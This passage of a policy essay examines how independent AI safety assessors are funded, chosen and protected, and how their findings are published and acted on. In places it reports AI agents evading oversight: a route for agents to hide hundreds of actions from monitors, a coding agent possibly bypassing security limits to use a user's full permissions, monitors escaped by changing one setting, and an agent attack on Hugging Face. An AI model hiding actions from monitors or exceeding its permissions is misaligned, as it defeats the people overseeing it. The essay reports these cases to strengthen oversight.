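Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which would make a plant in the middle cleaner than about 58% of its peers if pollution levels followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Because the researchers had chosen the plants at random, the new system is a much more likely cause of these changes than any difference between the two groups.

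In the Illinois audits, the company will choose the auditor and pay the fee, as companies did under Gujarat's old system. The experiment changed these two arrangements first, and its result is a good reason to expect some leniency in Illinois and to try a different arrangement. The result also suggests that accurate audits can change what companies do as well as what they report.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller or less certain effect in AI. The economists changed four things at once (the choice of auditor, the source of the money, the repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy), so we can't tell from their main result how much each contributed. A pooled fund without repeat measurements might achieve much less.

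Pollution audits are also easier to recheck than AI risk assessments. An engineer can put a probe into a chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe this way. A second team could recheck narrower claims, such as the share of simulated attacks that a company's monitors miss. If a fund paid assessors for accuracy, it would have to base the payment on such claims.

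The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them, whereas an AI company that dislikes its assigned assessor can withdraw from a voluntary scheme. Finally, the cluster of readings just below the limit suggests that many auditors knowingly reported false numbers, so the experiment is stronger evidence about dishonest reporting than about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe.

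### Who pays for AI assessment now

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid depending on developers. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

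In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC compares this with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years, but METR is clearly no longer tiny and now has alternatives to company money.

METR still depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. A donor can decline to renew a grant, but a developer can cut off access to the models METR studies. When Adan and colleagues rate evaluators, they count a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will, but count free credits from a model provider as only partly under its control. By that standard, METR controls its money but only part of what it needs to run its tests.

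Donors can also influence an evaluator. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* notes that several of METR's funders have close links to effective altruism. An evaluator that depends on donors who worry about AI might be tempted to overstate a danger, and one that depends on a developer might be tempted to do the opposite. METR's mix of public, foundation and individual funding reduces this pressure, but many of its private donors may share the same worries.

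Xataka also reports that METR has hired former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These people know how a developer works and where to look for problems, but they may also have friends, shares or old disagreements at their former employer. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues instead that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and more established industries. Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable funding too unpredictable to support the whole field. It also seems fairer for companies that profit from AI to pay for checking it than for charities to do so.

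Investors have started to fund commercial evaluators too. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform on industry tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will want it to win customers and grow, which gives it a further reason to keep developers happy if they are among its clients.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. It cited the urgency of the work and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, on the question an auditor faces after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Accenture is large enough to survive losing one contract, but it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, so an unfavourable report could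 damage a product that the evaluators' colleagues help to sell.

### What each remedy can and cannot fix

The remedies address different kinds of dependence, and most of them reduce the already small supply of available assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Money alone may not increase that number quickly. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its recent fundraising.

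| Remedy | Main threat it reduces | Cost when experts are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Dependence on one company's fees | Most of the field may depend on one funder |
| Assignment by a public body | Shopping for a lenient assessor | The assigned team may lack the right skills |
| Disclosure | Hidden shares, fees and relationships | Little work, but some experts may decline to take part |
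| Rotation | Familiarity and repeat business | New teams spend time learning the company's systems |
| Cooling-off period | Hope of a future job | Fewer people want to become assessors |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which the leading companies would each contribute 0.05% of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI. Using 2025 investment figures, they calculate that a company investing $19 billion would pay about $10 million a year and one investing $100 billion would pay $50 million. If five companies invested $50 billion each, the fund would receive $125 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors.

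The fund would help an assessor who gave one company a bad report, because that company could not cancel the next contract. It would help less if all five companies disliked the same assessor and complained to the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's own Frontier Model Forum to help set up the fund and provide the initial money. They also want the fund's managers to consult civil society, but that would not prevent a company that pays voluntarily from threatening to stop. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The managers should also have fixed terms that the companies cannot cut short.

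Insurers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural clients for auditors because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. However, an insurer has little reason to measure losses above its policy limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer pays the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Brundage and colleagues say that evidence on alternative ways to pay auditors is limited and do not recommend any one model.

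A company that pays into a pool could still shop around if it kept the right to choose its assessor. A public body could prevent this by assigning one, as happened at the Gujarat plants. According to CNBC, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. This could make assignment easier, since a regulator could draw lots among the registered auditors.

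Assigning assessors by lot works badly if they have different skills. Apollo Research specialises in deception by models and SecureBio in biology, so a random draw could send SecureBio to examine whether an agent hides its intentions. The regulator would need to hold a separate draw for each subject among the assessors qualified in it. If only two teams were qualified and one had recently worked for the company, only one would be eligible and a draw would be impossible. Government officials may also want a domestic company to succeed, so the body that assigns assessors should publish its rules and the result of each draw.

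Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest. Under the rule Charnock and colleagues describe, American audit firms must list in writing every relationship that might reasonably affect their independence, both before accepting a client and every year afterwards. A reader who learns that an assessor owns shares in the company it assesses can treat a favourable report with caution. But the reader can't tell how much the shares affected the report, so it is better to remove a large conflict than to disclose it.

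Rotation replaces assessors before they become too close to a company's staff. If a new team needs three months to learn the company's systems, it spends a quarter of a one-year term learning them, but about 8% of a three-year term. With three qualified teams and three-year terms, the first team would return in the tenth year, when most of the people it knew might have left. A shorter term would be hard to justify unless many more assessors became available.

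Cooling-off periods reduce the temptation to please a future employer, and nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors already use them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors might have to wait before joining either the company they assessed or one of its competitors. In frontier AI, including competitors would rule out almost every similar employer, so a young researcher might prefer to join a developer straight away rather than become an assessor. A fund could pay people during the waiting period, or the rule could cover only the company assessed. The narrower rule would still allow an assessor to write a harsh report to help a competitor and then take a job there, but this seems a smaller danger than having too few assessors.

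Brundage and colleagues want the waiting period to apply in both directions, so that a developer's staff cannot leave and immediately assess their former employer. Charnock and colleagues agree that ties need managing carefully but reject a blanket ban on anyone with past links to a frontier developer, because it would exclude too many of the people who understand the systems. A former Anthropic engineer could reasonably assess Google DeepMind after declaring any shares in either company.

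Support for these ideas comes from a small group. Alejandro Tlaie helped write both the proposal for a pooled fund and the paper by Charnock and colleagues. Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI or want to. They know the practical problems better than most, but they also stand to gain from more paid assessment.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have started to set terms together, which makes it harder for a company to get weaker terms by choosing among them. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise, evaluators need open-ended access to question the model, enough computing power to repeat and change their tests, and enough time to do them properly. They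 must also control the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the later conditions for embedded evaluators rule out significant commercial ties with the developer and rewards that depend on the findings. Evaluators should also have full editorial control, and disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. Accenture would struggle to meet the condition on commercial ties because it does other business with Anthropic, while METR meets it more easily.

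These standards would work best if most evaluators refused to accept less. SecureBio, which helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, still ran its rushed test of Astra. A small organisation that refuses a rushed test may leave the public with no outside test. A regulator could remove this dilemma by making the minimum testing time a condition of release.

### Who is able to assess frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues note that all eight founders of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or Britain. Government institutes are spread across more countries, but their roles differ. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Commission. In each test, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

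Australia ran its own tests in two of the three exercises. France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran some in the third. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of them, so national income cannot fully explain which participants ran tests. Canada's institute translated material and analysed the results for Cantonese and Farsi. Either country's institute may have chosen its role, and the published reports may omit some of its work, so they do not prove that either was unable to do more.

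The division of work can affect the results. In the third exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Kenya's own tasks depended on scoring tools that others had built. Adan and colleagues cannot show that this arrangement caused the errors, but people who speak a language well are more likely to notice when a score is wrong.

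Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects and rated only two as highly independent. In one, Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on advanced processors. The other, led from South Africa, used university computers, some rented cloud computing and volunteers to test how well models recognise sentiment in local languages. Both teams controlled their own designs and resources. Adan and colleagues rated no team that designed its own tests but relied on other people's computing as more than partly independent, though this partly reflects how they define independence.

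Useful independent work can therefore be cheap when the question is narrow and the model is already available. A forum on discrimination could commission local teams to test hiring or medical systems in languages that developers neglect. But none of the 12 projects reported access to an unreleased model or to the inner workings of a proprietary one. A forum that wants to examine the agents OpenAI or Anthropic use internally will therefore find far fewer candidates.

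China is another gap, as Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese frontier models before release as of January 2026. Foreign assessors would have to comply with Chinese rules that keep important data in the country, while American restrictions limit access in the other direction. A joint report that relied only on American and British assessors would therefore contain much more information about American companies than about their Chinese competitors.

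### Choosing the members of a thematic forum

Six forums with 15 members each would need 90 people. If the world had 300 full-time safety evaluators, filling every seat from that group would take almost a third of them away from part of their testing work. It makes more sense to give a few seats in each forum to evaluators and the rest to people such as hospital security managers, biologists, statisticians and lawyers. Many of these other members will have no ties to an AI company, and they can question assumptions that evaluators share.

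The forum's organisers should choose members from an open list of qualified applicants, and no donor or company should have a veto. They could draw lots when several people are equally suitable. Limiting each donor's share of the budget would also help. If a forum costs $2 million a year and no donor gives more than 15%, losing one donor costs it at most $300,000 a year. If one foundation gives half the budget and is displeased with the forum, it could force the forum to close by withdrawing its money.

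A total ban on members with ties would remove people whom the forum needs, and the rules that Morse and colleagues proposed for the UN panel allowed a few industry members in each working group for the same reason. The organisers can instead match the restriction to the tie. Here is how they might treat four members of the imagined cyber forum:

| Member | Tie | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator at a non-profit | Uses one developer's models without paying | Publishes the value of the free use and does not lead work on that developer |
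| Former developer employee | Owns shares that cannot yet be sold | Explains how the systems work but does not vote on findings about the company |
| Insurer | Sells cover against cyberattacks | Declares the interest and does not draft advice on insurance |
| Academic | Is discussing a job with a developer | Stops work on all frontier developers until the talks end |

The insurer's tie is easy to overlook because it doesn't involve an AI company. A frightening forecast could help sell policies, so this member's interest may push the estimate upwards. The academic should declare the job negotiations when they begin, because the temptation is strongest before a contract is signed.

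Members would serve for three years, and about a third would leave each year, so the forum would always have some experienced members. They would also agree not to take a job for one year with any company whose private evidence they had examined. This restriction would not apply to members who worked only from public documents, so those seats would be easier to fill.

The editors can check whether the remaining ties affect the forum's estimates. Suppose the 12 members of the cyber forum without a relevant tie put the chance of a catastrophe at an average of 12%, while the four with ties average 4%. The mean for all 16 is then 10%. The four may be biased, or they may know about safeguards that the others have not seen. The editors should print both the 10% mean for the whole forum and the 12% mean for members without ties, and ask the four to name the evidence that makes them less worried.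 If that evidence is confidential, a member without ties who is allowed to see it could check whether it supports the lower figure.

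## Who controls what is published and what follows a finding

An assessor who works inside a company usually has to agree to keep much of what they see secret. If they find a serious fault, the company has a large say in whether the public hears about it and whether anyone fixes it.

### From the assessor's notes to a repair

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026, for a pilot review of its monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to get around security limits and use all of a person's permissions.

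OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on October 22, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

A finding can get stuck at any of six steps. Most of the remedies below come from Charnock and colleagues.

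| Step | How the finding can stop there | What would keep it moving |
|---|---|---|
| Company review | The company disputes the fault or delays its comments | A deadline, with comments limited to errors and sensitive details |
| Redaction | The company removes the evidence | A short list of permitted reasons |
| Publication | The company blocks the report | Editorial control for the assessor |
| Escalation | The finding stays with the team that caused the fault | A named senior employee, then the board |
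| Response | The company accepts the finding and does nothing | A public plan with dates, and reasons for any refusal |
| Check | Nobody tests the repair | A retest by the assessor |

These steps can happen in a different order. Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring within a day of hearing about it from METR, long before the public learned of it. Publication matters more when a company is slow to act or disagrees with the finding.

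Kalkar and colleagues want the company to document what it changed and why, and to send that record to the assessor and the public body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the system in the setting where people use it and check that the repair had not broken something else.

Repeating the original test is not enough to confirm a fix. At Anthropic, METR found that monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from the coding tool Claude Code, so an agent could escape them by changing one setting. Engineers could block that change and overlook another with the same effect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the end of October that, in a replay of the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew how that attack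 had worked. An outside assessor should also try attacks that the engineers have never seen.

### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure:

| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Companies may agree more readily | No public pressure to repair faults |
| Statement | Who assessed the company, when and why | Little risk of exposing secrets | People may mistake the visit for a good result |
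| Summary | Main findings, limits and recommendations | Less work to prepare and review | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| Detailed report | Methods, evidence and open questions as well | Outsiders can test the reasoning | More secrets to protect and more disputes |

A summary that mentions "some gaps in monitoring" could describe a system that misses one harmful action in a thousand or one in three. The two sides may also disagree about what the summary should include. A company might want to omit a near miss because nobody was harmed, even though it exposed an important weakness.

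Some agreements could include an *exit clause*, which would let the company block publication of the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the visit. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, and it is better than the silent exit METR offered in its four-company pilot. But a company would have the most reason to use the clause after a bad result.

Control over publication can also depend on when testing happens. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI let evaluators of GPT-5 publish independent tests of the released model without permission, but required approval to publish work done before release under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI therefore had the most control over the results that could have influenced the release.

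Charnock and colleagues prefer detailed reports. These are also the right default for a forum, because its members have to judge how strong the evidence is. A forum that receives only a summary should give it less weight.

### What an assessor can reasonably withhold

The international network of government institutes that ran the three joint tests also develops common methods for testing AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document and several posts by members. One of the posts, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), recommends that evaluators be open by default and publish the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and their own conflicts of interest.

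If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. A reader who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the rival is better, which the scores alone don't establish.

The Canadian institute would withhold test material on weapons or cyberattacks, as well as methods for getting past a model's safeguards. It would also keep many test questions private, because developers might train later models on them and make the test useless. It says the public needs enough information to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more under controls, and developers may need every detail of a weakness to repair it. Kalkar and colleagues add a fourth audience, the businesses that use a model. A hospital, for example, should learn how a model performs in its own wards without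 receiving the developer's trade secrets.

Security is a good reason to withhold a detail, but that reason often weakens with time. A description of a fault usually helps attackers less once the company has repaired the fault and an assessor has checked the repair. The agreement should therefore set a date for reconsidering each security redaction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols.

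Trade secrets are harder to define. Dario Amodei has proposed letting a company redact information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Almost any bad finding could hurt sales, so a company could call it commercially sensitive. A narrower rule would protect only information that a competitor could use to build or improve a product.

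Assessors should say whether a redaction changes their own conclusions and whether it prevents readers from checking them. Because assessors have seen the missing evidence, they may still stand by a conclusion that readers can no longer check. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo explain both effects. A useful note would say, "The company removed the main test behind our third conclusion. We stand by the conclusion, but readers cannot verify it."

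The number of redactions can matter too. Suppose an assessor makes 20 favourable findings and 20 unfavourable ones, and the company removes eight of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see 12 unfavourable findings out of 32, or about 38% instead of 50%. The assessor could publish the original totals without revealing any secret.

### How often companies respond in public

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that companies act on outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

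The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. For a response to count, the company had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

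They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have fixed far more faults than the study could detect, because it counts a developer as not responding if it fixes a fault quietly or credits its own staff. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings that had no documented response, 43% of all 179 findings would be unaddressed, not 86%. Companies can also announce safeguards that do not work, so the 25 documented responses do not prove that 25 faults were fixed. The study is strong evidence that companies rarely report publicly what they do with findings, but weaker evidence that they ignore them.

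The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal duties to respond, repair and verify, based on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Charnock and colleagues make similar recommendations, but Casper helped write both papers, so the second is not independent support for the first.

A forum could add to this evidence with little effort by keeping a public list of findings, each labeled "no response," "repair promised," "company reports a repair," or "assessor has verified the repair." OpenAI's patches after the summer pilot would be labeled "company reports a repair."

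### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who know where the problems are. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside evaluation organisation, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

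The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what came before. In September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni says its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. They asked to see three researchers' phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

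Two of the fired OpenAI employees link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni recalls being told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to safety organisations. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, says the only reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

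OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for firing them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders deny that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They mention a further breach of trust but do not describe it.

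Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI appointed Korbak to work with the investigators, so it had authorised at least some of the contact. The dispute is therefore about what the researchers shared and how, which disappearing messages make harder to establish. A company may punish someone for leaking trade secrets, but if it does not explain what they did wrong, their colleagues have to guess which conversations are safe.

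Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Suppose three engineers know about a fault, and each independently has a one in five chance of telling an assessor. The chance that at least one does is 49%. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to one in 20, the chance that at least one tells the assessor falls to 14%.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes an open letter in which the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13.

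The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. The new terms still put employees who speak to assessors at risk. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against rumours but relies partly on OpenAI to confirm its own faults, although Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses.

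In October, Anthropic announced a deal to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, which is a clearer rule than a list of approved people, but one of those categories is the design of its models. The dismissed researchers had warned that new designs could hide a model's reasoning, so METR might be unable to learn about one of the changes that matter most for safety.

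### Safe harbour and whistleblower protection

A *safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to take legal action against assessors for good-faith work within agreed limits. Without one, assessors who try to break through a company's access controls may worry that the company will treat the test as hacking, which gives them a reason to test less or soften their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues note that the American cybersecurity agency CISA already recommends making a similar promise to people who look for security flaws.

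The contract has to define which tests it covers and when the protection ends. A contract that covered only the assessors would not help an employee in Korbak's position. The contract also would not oblige the company to invite the same assessor back.

*Whistleblower protection* covers people who report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities. Charnock and colleagues want it to protect individual assessors from retaliation by both the developer and their own organisation, which may not want to lose its access. They would write exceptions into confidentiality agreements so that assessors can use whatever whistleblowing rights they have. They acknowledge that the events these exceptions should cover may be hard to define. The developer's employees also need protection, since they may notice a fault long before an assessor arrives.

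### Taking a concern to the board or the government

Good information does not help if the people who receive it cannot or will not act on it. Constantin reports that, according to a letter from House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule.

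Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors first send findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who would have to oversee the response. That person may still want to protect a release date, so assessors would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Escalation works only if that body is independent of management and can order changes. An assessor who has already left may not know that the company ignored the problem.

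If the assessor found a possible legal violation or an imminent danger, its last resort would be to send a largely unredacted report to a government body with the power to investigate or require repairs. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on the threshold for reporting and the recipient, but accept that this may be difficult while companies can refuse assessments altogether.

A forum could set deadlines to prevent delay. If agents could exploit a fault immediately, the forum might give the safety officer two days and the board another five before informing the government. Waiting for the courts is slower. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control.

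### Recording dissent within a forum

The members of a forum may also disagree. If everyone had to approve every line, as governments do with the climate panel's summaries, one member could remove a warning. If a simple majority decided and the report gave only the majority's view, readers would not know that anyone had objected.

Suppose the 16 members of the imagined cyber forum discuss a gap in a company's monitoring. Ten call it serious, five call it minor, and one steps aside because of a financial interest. The report should print the count and give the five a page to explain their view in their own words. The editors should remove from that page only what the redaction rules would remove from the main text.

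The dissenters should also say what would change their minds. For example, they might accept that the gap is serious if an agent could find it without human help. An assessor could test this, and the forum could return to the disagreement the following January. Members who fear for their careers could dissent anonymously, as long as the editors had checked their conflicts of interest.

The threshold for escalating a concern should be lower than for publishing it, because a delay may do more harm than a false alarm. The forum could let any three members send a concern to a company's board, provided they state how many other members disagreed. Members might misuse this power to harass a company they dislike, so the forum should report publicly each year how many concerns were sent this way and how many proved justified.

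## Recurring international dialogues on AI safety

Experts and officials from rival countries already meet regularly to discuss the dangers of AI, and several of these meetings produce a joint text. Some are Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of experts held outside government negotiations. None of the meetings below publishes a yearly estimate of risk, but their organisers have had to decide whom to invite and how much to keep private, as the organisers of a thematic forum would.

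| Meeting | Convener and funding | Participants | Frequency | Product | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Four senior scientists, supported by the Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies | Mostly Chinese and Western scientists, with some company staff and former officials | Four meetings from October 2023 to July 2025 | Short signed statements | Officials heard the proposals, but no policy has been traced to them |
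| AI summits | The host government | Governments, companies and researchers | Four from 2023 to 2026 | Declarations and pledges | The International AI Safety Report and some company safety frameworks |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The United Nations | All member states, companies, academics and civil society | July 2026, then May 2027 | Public debate and written submissions | Too early to tell |
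| Network of AI institutes | Member governments | Government testers from nine countries and the European Commission | Three joint tests so far | Test results and guidance on methods | Shared testing methods |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government | More than 100 people from 13 countries, including developers and officials | April 2025 and May 2026 | A list of research priorities | None traced |
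| US-China Track 2 dialogues | Think tanks and universities, with no single funder | Researchers and company staff | Irregular | Often nothing public | Some came just before an official agreement, but no link is shown |

### Statements written by scientists

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford on October 31, 2023, just before the summit at Bletchley Park. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. The organisers planned a fifth for early 2026, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, but there seems to be no public record of that meeting.

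The scientists agree on a statement and then take it to decision-makers. In Venice, they spent the first day discussing topics such as early-warning thresholds and international governance. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) explains that these discussions became the basis of the statement, which the scientists presented to policymakers on the second day. In Beijing and Shanghai, they met senior Chinese officials and company executives after agreeing on the text.

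Three of the statements develop the idea of "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. In Beijing, the scientists proposed banning the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Under the Venice statement, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces, developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such red lines. In Shanghai, the scientists asked for red lines that apply worldwide, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

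The Beijing statement was meant to rule out behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The organisers describe no procedure for recording when a system crosses a red line or for checking what governments and companies did after the last statement.

They also do not explain who writes the first draft or what happens when someone objects to a sentence. The list of signatories shows who agreed but not who refused. If 35 people attended a meeting and 28 signed, a reader would see 28 names and might assume everyone agreed.

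Some signatories work for AI companies. Zhang Peng, the founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing, and Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed in Venice. Their signatures do not bind their employers. More than two years after Zhang signed, Z.ai had no safety framework for SaferAI to score.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) documents its procedure more clearly. The first draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. It went to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone at the conference, who sent written comments and discussed them in person. After several rounds, the final text set out points of "broad consensus".

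Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed, as did officials from Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Agreement was easier because the text covers technical research and leaves out policy. Casper and Mindermann compare this cooperation to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because neither gains from a crash.

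The participants also update their priorities in response to events. In 2026 they added a fourth area of research, on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse, because recent incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

At least eight of the 14 steering committee members had also taken part in IDAIS, so the two groups are not independent of each other.

### Summits and the UN dialogue

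Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland plans to host another in Geneva in 2027. The host government chooses the emphasis, so Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. Hosts have no duty to follow up on promises made at the previous summit.

The UN General Assembly created its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the UN scientific panel. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject, though one speaker on the second day counted 170 of the 193 countries.

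Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, list its four themes:

- the opportunities and implications of AI
- the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Contributors sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum that let governments choose its themes might therefore spend less time on risk than its other contributors wanted.

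The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records two useful proposals from the session on safety. Costa Rica's representative wanted countries to agree before the 2027 meeting on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI suggested defining a baseline of good practice and measuring progress against it at every UN dialogue.

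Shared terms are hard to agree on because different rules can use the same word for different requirements. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys described trying to use AI to match one set of rules with another. Both an ISO standard and the EU's AI Act require "transparency", but he said that the standard means being able to explain a model, while the Act also requires evidence such as system logs. A company could therefore meet the standard's requirement but not the Act's. A forum that collected reports from several countries would have to check what each company did before counting how many were "transparent".

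Finlay's plan would need many sessions to work, but Tanner and colleagues report that the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Two meetings allow only one comparison, which is not enough to show a trend.

### Unofficial talks between China and the United States

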